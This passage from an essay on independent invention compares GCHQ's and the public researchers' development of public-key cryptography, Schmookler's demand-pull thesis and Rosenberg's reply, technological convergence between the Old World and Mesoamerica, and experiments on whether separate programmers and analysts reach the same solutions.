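In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published the method now called RSA, after their initials. It works like Cocks's method, except that the recipient can choose how many copies of the message the sender multiplies together. With the primes above, the sender could multiply three 2s instead of fifteen. Ellis called the differences superficial, since Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

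The other main method lets two people create a shared key in public. Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 2 and 13. Alice secretly chooses 4, multiplies four 2s to get 16, and sends the remainder after dividing by 13, which is 3. Bob secretly chooses 5, multiplies five 2s to get 32, and sends the remainder, 6. Alice then multiplies four 6s, Bob multiplies five 3s, and each divides by 13. Both get a remainder of 9, which is their shared key and which neither of them sent. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published this exchange in 1976, and Ellis says that Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ had already thought of it.

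| Step | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of doing without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| The method based on two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| The key exchange | Williamson, after January 1974; written down in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

### What secrecy shows about order and function

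GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman did not know of it, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Cocks's dated note proves that claim for the method based on primes.

The written evidence for the key exchange is weaker. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a longer procedure in which the two sides pass a scrambled message back and forth three times. Williamson's first note on the shorter exchange, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), is from August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference. He wrote that he had delayed it partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. Ellis's statement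 that Williamson had thought of the exchange much earlier is plausible, but it rests on a colleague's memory.

Whichever date is used, GCHQ developed the two main methods in the opposite order from the public researchers. Neither method depends on the other, so the mathematics allowed either order. This is a real example of Drago's point that dependencies between technologies leave many orders open. In both histories, though, the general idea came before any practical method.

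The two groups did not find all the same things. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a scheme in 1977 based on a different hard problem, finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis says nobody at GCHQ had anticipated it, though it proved insecure. Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History* notes that GCHQ's work also did not include digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. This was a more important omission. Cocks's arithmetic can produce signatures if the recipient applies the secret step first, but GCHQ wanted to protect military messages, whereas signatures are most useful to people who don't already trust each other. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts the agency's claims but thinks it never understood the significance of its work.

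Other methods were also possible, but neither group had found them by 1977. In 1978 Robert McEliece published one based on error-correcting codes, and researchers have since developed several others, so the close match doesn't mean that only one solution existed. Both groups looked for an operation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and both knew the number theory that mathematicians learn as students. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour to find a method once they had heard Ellis's idea, which suggests that these were the easiest solutions for people with their training to find.

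### Algorithms as a mixed case

An algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, is partly a discovery and partly an invention. In Cocks's method, a theorem guarantees that the recipient recovers the right message. The theorem is as true in California as in Britain, so people who work out its consequences have to agree.

But the method is also supposed to keep messages secret, and it can fail at that. A quick way to split large numbers into primes would make the code useless, even though the theorem would still be true. The method is therefore a device by Polanyi's test of success and failure. Williamson had no proof that his own method was secure, though he added that ordinary codes had none either. The missing signatures show that people must also decide what they want an algorithm to do.

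The law has had to treat at least some algorithms as inventions. The RSA encryption algorithm was under an American patent until September 2000, although nobody could patent the theorem behind it. Algorithms devised more than once, such as backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, are therefore good evidence against a sharp line between discovery and invention. They are weaker evidence about machines, where materials, costs and surrounding equipment give designers more to disagree about.

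The timing of public-key cryptography depended on more than mathematical knowledge. The number theory behind Cocks's method dates from the eighteenth century or earlier, but the armed forces' problem with keys became severe much later, and the calculations were impractical without computers. Even in 1976, Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes for one exchange. At GCHQ, nearly four years also passed between Ellis's proof and Cocks's note, apparently mainly because the problem had not reached someone with the right training.

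### Schmookler's questions for Ogburn's followers

The American economist Jacob Schmookler thought such delays exposed a gap in Ogburn's view that existing knowledge makes the next invention inevitable. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) accepted that every new idea builds on earlier ones, but he asked what determines the lag between the necessary knowledge and the invention that uses it. He also asked why people make some inventions and not others, since any body of knowledge presumably permits many that never appear.

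He answered both questions mainly by pointing to the costs and benefits that inventors expect, with some room for curiosity, attitudes to risk and chance. An improvement to a locomotive costs about as much to invent whether railways plan to buy ten locomotives or a thousand, but it earns far more if they plan to buy a thousand. An inventor with several half-finished ideas will tend to finish the one that will sell.

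Schmookler applied this to the car, arguing that the industry could have come nearly a hundred years sooner if the wealthy had wanted mechanical toys. Engine-driven road vehicles existed more than a century before the car industry, and steam buses ran on some English roads in the early nineteenth century. His argument is a fair challenge to the view that the petrol engine set the date, because buyers in 1900 could also choose steam or electric cars. But he offered no evidence that a car of 1800 would have been good enough to support an industry, and calling both the early vehicles and the later cars "automobiles" ignores a century of improvements.

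### Railway patents and railway investment

His main evidence came from railways, farming, paper making and petroleum refining. For railways he had about 90,000 American patents spanning more than a century. Their number rose and fell with investment in the industry and with railway share prices, which he used to measure expected profit. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents usually turned up or down one to three years after investment did. Since the Patent Office took a year or two to grant a patent, he concluded that inventing and investing rose and fell at about the same time.

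The match could also have arisen because new inventions gave railways something to invest in. To check this, Schmookler's team compiled a chronology of about 250 important railway inventions since 1800, dated where possible to when they were made. He marked its rises and falls in the way most favourable to the idea that inventions came first. But at seven low points, the number of inventions turned before investment three times and after it four times. At seven peaks, it turned before investment three times, after it twice, and at the same time twice. The two series seem to move together, with neither consistently leading.

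The test is weak, however. From 1870 to 1938 the chronology contains only 10 to 19 inventions in any nine-year period, so one or two different choices could move a turning point. The patents are stronger evidence because they are so numerous, but most describe minor improvements. Schmookler also left out inventions that many industries used, such as motors and bearings, and he acknowledged that the pioneering inventions must come before an industry can invest in anything. His data therefore help explain when people improved the railway, but are of little use in explaining when the first railway had to appear.

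The other industries fitted the pattern less well. Petroleum refining had two waves of invention, which followed the demand for kerosene and then for petrol. In farming, patents and investment in machinery rose together until about 1915, after which patents declined while investment rose slowly. In paper making, Schmookler suspected that the important inventions might have come first and attracted the investment.

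He also asked his researchers to record anything that had prompted the roughly 1,000 inventions in their four chronologies. Where they found a reason, it was nearly always a practical problem in the industry. A scientific discovery seemed to have been the direct stimulus in only one or two cases, in refining and paper making. He compared science to "a book on a reference shelf", which people take down when they need it.

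This finding counts against the idea that each discovery soon leads to the inventions it makes possible. But the records contain no reason for most of the inventions, and he left hybrid corn off his farming list, admitting that its inclusion might have made science look more important. An invention can also depend on a discovery that did not prompt it. Many refining methods needed chemistry, even though a commercial problem had led the inventor to consult it.

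Schmookler's evidence supports one of Barnett and colleagues' premises by showing that inventors move towards profitable problems, but it also makes their conclusion more conditional. When traffic moved to the roads after about 1910, railway patents fell along with investment. If Schmookler was right about the cause, some railway improvements that existing knowledge allowed probably came late or never came. A tax, a subsidy or a rival product can have the same effect by changing what inventors expect to earn.

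### Rosenberg's reply

Schmookler made his argument in a 1966 book, and the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg answered it in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974). He read Schmookler as claiming that, at a given state of science, every industry could get as many inventions as it would pay for, and at the same price. Rosenberg objected that inventions are not equally possible in all industries, because some branches of knowledge develop much sooner than others. Demand cannot produce an invention before the necessary knowledge exists. People in 1700 badly wanted to survive infected wounds, for example, but no one then knew how to make an antibiotic at any price.

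Rosenberg concluded that economists need to study failures to judge how much a lack of knowledge limits invention. Patents mostly record ideas that their inventors thought would work, so counting them makes demand look more powerful than it is. The dozens of failed steam turbines before the 1880s are the kind of evidence he wanted.

Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, later tested Schmookler's claim about which industries attract inventions. Schmookler had found, in up to 23 industries, that differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents on equipment. Scherer used patents from 443 large American companies and covered 245 manufacturing industries. He found that investment accounted for only about 54 per cent of the variation in equipment patents, and that comparable measures of demand accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the variation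 in materials patents. He could not tell how much of the drop came from errors in classifying patents or from Schmookler's choice of industries. He also found that differences in technical opportunity affected where inventions came from, as one would expect from Rosenberg's argument.

In a later article, Rosenberg and David Mowery criticised the wider research on demand. AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* summarises their complaint that some studies defined demand too broadly and left out basic research. If demand is defined broadly enough, it can explain any successful invention, since somebody must have wanted it, but it can't explain the timing, because people may have wanted the same thing for centuries.

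Aluminium shows both kinds of delay. Chemists first isolated the metal in the 1820s, and before then no amount of money could have bought a smelter. From the mid-1850s the main obstacle was the cost of electricity, which fell as engineers improved the dynamo, largely to power electric lights. Demand for electric lighting therefore partly determined when aluminium became cheap.

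## What societies without contact had in common

Hall and Héroult worked on different continents, but they had learned much the same chemistry. A stricter test compares inventors whose societies shared no books, tools or teachers. The best case is the Americas, which were separated from Eurasia and Africa for thousands of years. People had reached the Americas from Asia by about 15,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land route about 11,000 years ago. The few known contacts between then and 1492, such as a short-lived Norse settlement in Newfoundland, brought no writing, carts or astronomy.

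Barnett and colleagues rely on this case, comparing Aztec Mexico with the Spain of 1519 and listing shared features, including irrigation, street grids, zero, currency and taxation. But Spain had invented few of these things. Its writing and main crops came from the Near East, and its zero came from India through Arabic mathematicians. The Aztecs also inherited much from earlier Mexican peoples. The evidence for independent invention therefore comes from comparing the two hemispheres as wholes, and the most useful comparisons often involve neither Aztecs nor Spaniards.

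If the objection from design is right, the two hemispheres should agree about natural facts and differ in their artifacts.

### The cycle of Venus

Venus appears before sunrise for about eight months, disappears behind the Sun, returns as an evening star for about eight months, and disappears again as it passes between the Sun and the Earth. The cycle takes 583.92 days on average.

The Dresden Codex, a Maya book made of bark paper, contains a table of 65 Venus cycles of 584 days each. That figure is about two hours too long, so the table's dates would be five days late by its end, after 104 years. An introductory page gives intervals for correcting the error. Scholars disagree about how Maya astronomers applied them, but their readings imply an average cycle of 583.92 or 583.93 days.

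Babylonian astronomers instead worked from the fact that Venus reappears as a morning star five times in about eight years, or every 584.4 days on average. Their later theory put 720 reappearances in 1,151 years, longer than anyone could have watched. In a study of Babylonian planetary theory, de Jong suggests that they calculated this from the position of Venus, which after eight years reappears about 2.5 degrees short of its earlier place in the sky. It therefore falls a full circle behind after 144 such periods, having reappeared 144 × 5 = 720 times in 144 × 8 − 1 = 1,151 years.

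| Source of the figure | Average cycle in days |
|---|---|
| Babylonian eight-year pattern | 584.4 |
| Babylonian 1,151-year period | 583.9 |
| Maya table, uncorrected | 584 |
| Maya table, corrected | 583.92 or 583.93 |
| Modern astronomy | 583.92 |

The Babylonians and the Maya used different arithmetic and got nearly the same answer, as the objection predicts. They also had similar reasons to watch the sky. The Babylonians read events there as omens, and the Maya table gives the ritual meaning of each reappearance. The regularity would have existed without that shared interest, but perhaps neither people would have recorded it.

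The Maya seem to have designed one part of their table, which divides the 584 days into 236 as morning star, 90 out of sight, 250 as evening star and 8 out of sight. In one typical cycle that de Jong calculated for Babylon, Venus was visible for about 260 days in the evening and 260 in the morning, with gaps of 4 and 64 days. Scholars still debate why the Maya divisions match the planet's actual appearances so loosely, but ritual probably mattered more than accuracy within each cycle.

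### Calendars and eclipses

Every calendar-maker faces the same lunar month, which averages 29.53 days, and the same solar year, which averages 365.24. Neither is a whole number of days, and the year is not a whole number of months.

According to *A Study of Babylonian Goal Year Astronomy*, each Babylonian month began when the new crescent Moon first became visible at sunset. Twelve months came to about 354 days, so officials added a thirteenth about every three years to keep the calendar aligned with the seasons. From about 480 BC, they added seven extra months at fixed points in each 19-year cycle.

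The Maya kept two counts of days that were not based on the Moon. One combined the numbers 1 to 13 with 20 day names, so it repeated every 260 days. The other had 18 months of 20 days plus five extra days, for a total of 365. A date given in both counts repeated every 52 years. The Maya added no leap days, so the 365-day count drifted against the seasons by about a day every four years.

These calendars differ in operating principle as well as form, which supports the objection. But Egypt's calendar, like the Maya one, had a year of exactly 365 days, which it divided into 12 months of 30 days with five left over. The Babylonian calendar, the only one of the two that the Egyptians could have known about, was less similar in this respect. There seem to be only a few good ways to handle the awkward numbers, and separate peoples sometimes choose the same one.

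People in the Basin of Mexico could fix the start of the solar year by watching where the Sun rose among the mountains, according to *Ancient inhabitants of the Basin of Mexico kept an accurate agricultural calendar*, so the slipping year was not a sign of ignorance. From Mount Tlaloc, two distant peaks line up so closely that they look like one, and the Sun rises behind them on 10 February.

The Dresden Codex also has a table for predicting eclipses, in which a natural fact is easy to separate from a design choice. *The design and reconstructible history of the Mayan eclipse table* (Justeson and Lowry, 2025) argues that the Maya originally chose the table's length, 405 lunar months, to fit their 260-day count rather than to predict eclipses. Those months last 11,959.9 days, almost exactly 46 rounds of the count. The Babylonians had no 260-day count, so they would have had no reason to choose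 405 months.

However, Justeson and Lowry also conclude that Maya astronomers most likely started each new table 358 or 223 months into the old one. Babylonian astronomers also used a 223-month interval, because eclipses recur after it. This match is less secure than the one for Venus, because Justeson and Lowry inferred the starting points from what would have kept the predictions accurate, whereas the Maya scribe wrote the Venus intervals down.

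### Writing

Writing is a harder test of convergence because nature contains no script to discover. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* lists at least three or four independent origins: Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica. It dates them between about 2500 BC and AD 1500 and includes a possible fifth in the eastern Pacific. *Information Revolutions and Information Transitions* dates the Mesopotamian invention to about 3300 BC. The dates probably differ because the later one is for signs that represent speech, while the earliest Mesopotamian tablets were mostly accounts. The earliest surviving Chinese writing dates from about 1200 BC. Mesoamerican writing began between 900 and 300 BC, depending on which inscriptions one accepts.

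The number of independent inventions of writing is uncertain because some societies may have got the idea through contact. Egyptians traded with Mesopotamia and may have heard that marks could stand for words. The people of Easter Island, in the Pacific, may have created their undeciphered script after they saw Spanish visitors write in 1770. *Mechanisms at the core of the Chinese script invention* reports general agreement that Chinese writing was original, though some scholars disagree. Mesoamerica is the only case in which an ocean rules out borrowing.

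The four early scripts all combine signs for whole words with signs for sounds, and each got its sound signs partly by a kind of pun. In Sumerian, the words for "arrow" and "life" sounded alike, so a scribe could write "life" with the sign for an arrow. A Maya scribe could write the name of King Pakal, which means "shield", with a picture of a shield or with three signs for the syllables *pa-ka-la*. According to the study of Chinese, signs in that script may have followed a similar path, from pictures through associated meanings and fixed conventions to sounds.

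The scripts have almost nothing in common in form. Barnett and colleagues attribute the differences to local materials, and say that writing emerged on papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. The earliest surviving examples are on bone, ivory and pottery in Egypt, on animal bones and turtle shells in China, and on stone in Mesoamerica, though earlier texts on perishable materials may have rotted. Clay explains the wedge shapes of Mesopotamian writing, but materials don't explain why Maya scribes packed their signs into square blocks and read them down pairs of columns.

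Early writers also used their scripts for different things. Mesopotamian officials counted goods, Chinese diviners recorded questions to ancestors and spirits, and Mesoamerican rulers put their names and dates on monuments. The alphabet, now the most widespread kind of writing, is close to a one-time invention, since scholars trace nearly every alphabet to one that Semitic speakers devised in or near Egypt in the early second millennium BC. No one in the Americas is known to have devised an alphabet before Europeans arrived.

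Barnett and colleagues also claim that certain technologies and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages". *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* tested something close to this on a fairly small sample of societies, with especially little data on taxation, and accounted for the common ancestry of their languages. It found that societies were very likely to adopt writing if they raised taxes and very unlikely to otherwise. States and writing tend to go together, but some states formed without writing. The Inca governed millions of people and kept their records on knotted cords, which work on a different principle. Having a literate neighbour didn't guarantee writing either. Iran bordered on Mesopotamia, but its people took up writing only now and then over thousands of years.

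### Five types of numerals

Chrisomalis (2010), in *Numerical Notation*, surveyed more than 100 numeral systems used over 5,500 years and found five basic types, which result from two design choices. The first is how to show the number of units, tens or hundreds. The designer can repeat a sign, use a different sign for each amount, or write a digit next to a sign for "ten" or "hundred". The second is whether signs have fixed values that readers add up or values that depend on their place.

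| Type | How it expresses 434 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated signs, added | Four signs for 100, three for 10 and four for 1 | Egyptian hieroglyphs |
| A sign for each amount, added | One letter for 400, one for 30 and one for 4 | Greek letters |
| Digit and power, added | Four, hundred, three, ten, four | Traditional Chinese |
| Repeated signs, by place | Seven wedges in the place for sixties, then signs for 14 | Babylonian |
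| A sign for each amount, by place | 4, 3, 4 | Modern Western |

Combining the three options with the two would give six types. The missing type would be redundant, because it would put a sign for "hundred" in a place that already means hundreds.

The small number of types is partly a product of the classification, because any system built on the powers of a base has to fit somewhere in it. The absence of other possible systems is better evidence that design is tightly constrained. For example, no society is known to have written numbers as products of primes, with 434 as 2 × 7 × 31, which would make addition difficult. In his thesis, *The Comparative History of Numerical Notation* (2003), Chrisomalis linked the systems into lines of descent, so they represent far fewer than 100 independent trials.

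Some of the matches do appear on both sides of the ocean, though. Aztec numerals repeat signs and add them, as Egyptian ones do. In the Dresden Codex, Maya scribes wrote counts of days with repeated dots and bars whose value depends on place, so that 434 is one 360, three 20s and 14. Babylonian numerals and the knots on Inca cords also use place value, in base 60 and base 10. The three peoples shared this principle even though they used different bases and recorded their numbers in paint, clay and string.

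Anyone who writes numbers with place value needs some way to show that a place is empty, and both Maya and Babylonian scribes came to use a sign for it. Zero is therefore a case of convergence, but the essay attributes it to the wrong pair of societies. Because the need for zero comes from place value, two peoples who share both do not show two separate coincidences.

### The wheel in Mesoamerica

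Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamerican potters made wheels. Bowers Museum's *Wheeled Jaguar Effigy, Veracruz, Mexico* describes a ceramic animal less than five inches long, from about AD 550–800, with wheels and axle holes in place of feet. But archaeologists have found no Mesoamerican carts, wagons or potter's wheels, so the essay is right about the wheel's operating principle but would be wrong if it meant transport.

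Drago argues against the essay by saying that the Aztecs knew of the wheel and used it in children's toys, but his claim also needs correcting. According to an article in the magazine *Cabinet*, based on Diehl and Mandeville's *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica* (1987), people had stopped making the wheeled figurines by the time of the Spanish conquest, so the Aztecs whom Cortés met may never have seen one. People had carefully placed the figurines in offerings connected with mound building, which is why most scholars now think they were mainly for ritual.

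The oldest known wheeled object is also a ceramic animal, a bull from western Ukraine that AramcoWorld's *Why Reinvent the Wheel?* dates to the early or middle fourth millennium BC. Potters in the Old and New Worlds put model animals on wheels some 4,000 years apart, but people built wagons only in the Old World.

The usual explanations for why Mesoamerica had no carts are that it had no horses or oxen to pull them, and that much of it is steep or thickly forested. The blog post *Real smart folks but no wheel* adds that the Maya moved goods by canoe. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Aztecs already made slaves carry loads. He also points to the Inca, who loaded packs onto llamas instead of harnessing them to carts.

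One theory of the wheel's origin helps his argument. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) uses engineering simulations to support the idea that miners in eastern Europe developed the wheel from rollers nearly 6,000 years ago. According to Live Science's *1st wheel was invented 6,000 years ago in the Carpathian Mountains*, people pushed the mine carts through the tunnels by hand. If that is right, the first carts needed no animals. But the simulations show only that each step would have been an improvement, and there is still no agreement on where the wheel came from.

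The same research also supports the terrain explanation. Georgia Tech (2024) quotes one of the researchers as saying that rollers work only on a straight path over flat, firm and level ground, which the mines provided. But the Maya had such ground in places. Drago quotes a description of limestone causeways ten to twelve feet wide, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles. Terrain is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of handcarts there.

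Cost is a better explanation. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Salute to the Wheel* reports that camels replaced wheeled transport across the Middle East and northern Africa between the second and sixth centuries AD, after roads had decayed and people had developed a better camel saddle. These societies had used carts for thousands of years and largely gave them up, so the cart is not the most efficient solution everywhere. A llama can pull a light cart, but it could also carry its load up the stairways on Inca roads, where a cart was useless. As for Drago's wheelbarrows, Europeans had carts for over 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, so people who already have wheels can evidently miss an obvious use for them.

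But a lack of draft animals or roads cannot explain why Mesoamericans had no potter's wheel. They made a great deal of pottery, and they knew how to use rotation because they spun cotton with weighted spindles. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* traces the use of rotation in the Old World to long before the first cart. Drago concludes that either societies choose their technologies or the best technology does not always appear. The evidence favours the second possibility, because nothing suggests that anyone in Mesoamerica considered a cart or a potter's wheel and rejected it.

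### Timing and order

The dates below are approximate, and archaeologists often revise them.

| Development | Earliest in the Old World | Mesoamerica |
|---|---|---|
| First domesticated crops | 9500–8500 BC | about 8000 BC |
| Villages that lived mainly by farming | about 8000 BC | about 2000 BC |
| Metalworking with smelted ore | about 5000 BC | about AD 650 |
| Wheels | about 3600 BC | first millennium AD, on figurines |
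| Writing | about 3300 BC | 900–300 BC |

Crops appeared in both hemispheres within about 1,500 years of each other, a short gap given that humans had existed for some 300,000 years before anyone farmed. The close dates may be due more to a shared change in climate than to any fixed timing in how technology develops. The last ice age ended around 9700 BC, and the warmer, steadier climate that followed made farming easier on every continent.

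After that, the dates spread out. Farming villages came about 6,000 years later in Mesoamerica, partly because its people had to breed maize from a grass with tiny ears. Writing came at least 2,400 years later. The claim that both would appear within a few thousand years of each other is right, but a margin that wide is little help in predicting whether a technology will come this decade or a century from now.

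The order in which technologies appeared also differed. People in Mesopotamia smelted copper long before they wrote. Mesoamericans wrote for about a thousand years before they worked metal, and they probably learned metalworking from South America. Neither skill depends on the other, so their order could vary, as Drago says dependencies allow. This difference also counts against the essay's claim that humanity develops technologies in roughly the same order. Farming did come before states and writing in both places, as expected if scribes and officials need other people to grow their food.

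### One large comparison

The essay lists similarities between the two hemispheres but no differences. Someone arguing the opposite could point out that the Aztecs had no iron, ploughs, wagons, alphabet or sailing ships. Both lists would be accurate, but neither would measure how often the hemispheres matched, because whoever compiled them would have picked the items after looking at the record.

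Australia rarely appears in these arguments. People had settled it by about 50,000 years ago and lived there with little outside contact until recent centuries. They managed the land with fire and built stone traps for fish and eels, but they developed no writing, metalworking or wheel. Climate, population and the lack of suitable plants and animals may explain this. Even so, anyone who cites Mexico as evidence that separate societies develop in similar ways has to include Australia in the comparison.

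Some of the similarities may be inherited. The first Americans brought fire, spears and dogs with them, and they had ten fingers, which make ten and twenty convenient bases for counting. *Humans 40,000 y ago* describes rows of repeated signs that people in Europe carved long before anyone wrote, and the habit of recording things with marks could be older than the settlement of the Americas. If so, the inventors of writing in both the Americas and the Old World inherited part of the idea.

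The Americas contain a second centre of invention, in the Andes, but maize and metalworking passed between it and Mesoamerica. In the Old World, ideas travelled between Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China. That leaves one large pair of well-separated societies to compare for each invention, one in the Old World and one in the Americas. A single match would be unsurprising if nine in ten societies would have settled on the same design, and also if only half would have.

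## Experiments that give independent people the same problem

Nobody can rerun history to get more comparisons like the one between the hemispheres. But experimenters can give the same problem to many people who don't communicate, record everyone who tried, and count the pairs of solutions that differ as well as those that match. They also know who copied whom, though their tasks are smaller and shorter than building a reactor.

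### Problems with a right answer

In the early 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side and vote, so two correct ones could outvote a faulty one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The method depends on programmers making different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million.

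In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar reflections, check 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a separate program they trusted.

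Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests if their failures had been unrelated. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In pure mathematics this makes no difference, but the programs rounded their numbers, and cosines barely change when angles are small. To three decimal places, for example, the cosines of 0.5 and 1 degree are both 1.000. Another task was to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked only one of these cases. About half of the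 faults appeared in two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis found that every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

The specification didn't require any of these mistakes. The students were free to differ on these details but often didn't, so freedom of design does not guarantee variety. Their agreement also doesn't show that they had found the one efficient method, because the code they had in common was faulty.

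Failures can also coincide when people make different mistakes, if some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of the tests are tricky, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one test in 1,000, but two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for unrelated failures. Programs that share a mistake can also rarely fail together. Four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made two or more of them fail the same test only eight times. The number of shared failures is therefore a poor measure of how often people had the same idea.

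The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

Each of those tests had one correct output. Many questions of fact also have one correct answer, but the evidence may be too weak for everyone to find it. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. All the teams had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, but each chose its own statistical method.

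The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for dark-skinned players, and the answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor the teams' ratings of each other's work readily explained the differences.

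Given these totals, two teams picked at random would have the same verdict 56 per cent of the time. Their methods matched far less often. Each team had to decide which other variables to adjust for, such as a player's position or league, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations, so at most 9 per cent of pairs can have used the same one.

The yes-or-no verdicts exaggerate the disagreement, because two teams can have nearly the same estimate when only one of them reaches statistical significance. Teams that adjusted for different variables were also answering slightly different questions. All the teams would have agreed on how many red cards the file contained, but players averaged fewer than one each, so any effect of skin tone was hard to separate from differences between referees, leagues and positions. The teams commented on each other's methods before their final analyses, so isolation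 doesn't explain the disagreement.

This complicates the objection from design, because evidence from nature leads investigators to agree only when it is strong enough to outweigh their own choices. Measurements of the speed of light meet that condition, but many findings in medicine and social science may not.

Few researchers can recruit 29 teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* passes on a suggestion that they instead run a "multiverse analysis", which carries out every defensible analysis of the data. This shows how many answers the evidence allows, but not which ones people would choose. People's choices can cluster, as those of Knight and Leveson's students did.

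### Problems with many workable answers

In *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013) set a task closer to engineering. Immune cells build the genes for their antibodies by joining segments from three sets and altering them along the way. Contestants had two weeks to write a program to identify which three segments had gone into each of 100,000 sequences. They earned points for the program's accuracy and speed.

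The organisers ran the contest on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, and described the problem without any biology. Of the 733 people who signed up, 122 submitted code, with 654 versions in total. Thirty submissions were more accurate than a standard tool called MegaBLAST. The three fastest could process a million sequences in 16 seconds, while MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

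Three computer scientists read all the code and identified ten basic techniques, such as processing several characters at once. The contestants had used 89 of the 1,024 possible combinations of these techniques. But Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, reported 56 combinations in the same 654 submissions in one passage and 54 in another. Counting the different designs is evidently hard even with the code in hand.

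The many combinations didn't all work equally well. Scores tended to rise with the number of techniques a program used, so some of the variety came from programs that had room for improvement. Eight submissions reached 80 per cent accuracy, which was close to the highest possible with that data. If those eight used different combinations, they would be good evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view that there is often only one efficient method, but they would support it if they all used the same one.

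The contest was also an experiment on copying. The organisers randomly divided the people who signed up into three groups of about 244. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, submissions stayed secret for a week and were open after that. In the third, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived, and part of the prize money went to people whose code the winners had reused.

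| | Secret throughout | Open after a week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Combinations of techniques | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The groups could not see each other's code, so a combination that appeared in more than one group was a multiple. The three groups' totals add up to 71 combinations. If only 56 of these were different, between 8 and 15 appeared in more than one group and at least 41 appeared in only one. The groups therefore repeated some of each other's designs, but not most of them.

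Boudreau and Lakhani measured concentration within each group using the same sum of squared shares as the match formula. It was about 0.10 in the secret group and 0.15 in the open one. These figures overstate the agreement between people, because most contestants submitted several versions of their own program.

Openness also discouraged people from taking part, which makes the smaller number of combinations harder to interpret. Both groups produced about 0.6 combinations for each person who submitted code, so the open group may have tried fewer designs because it had fewer people. Boudreau and Lakhani reply that a smaller group should overlap less, and that the equal ratios therefore suggest convergence. This is plausible, but they tested only one group under each rule.

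If they are right, people who can read each other's work settle on fewer designs, and in this contest they also reached better ones. So when everyone in an industry uses the same design, publication may be part of the reason.

People can also copy one another in sequence. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* covered an experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll faster down a pair of sloping rails. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds.

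In 14 of the chains, the students passed on only their wheels. The average speed of the final wheels rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first student in each chain to about 146 for the fifth, and the fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Yet the students' scores on a test of how the wheel worked stayed at about 4.5 out of 10. A design can therefore improve a good deal before anyone understands the regularity behind it.

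It is less clear whether separate chains reached the same arrangement. A wheel spins up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, but it starts better when more of the weight is towards the top and front. The best wheels had to balance these effects, and there was more than one way to get a good start. The published maps of the weights combine wheels from many chains, so they show which arrangements the students favoured but not how many chains ended with the same one.

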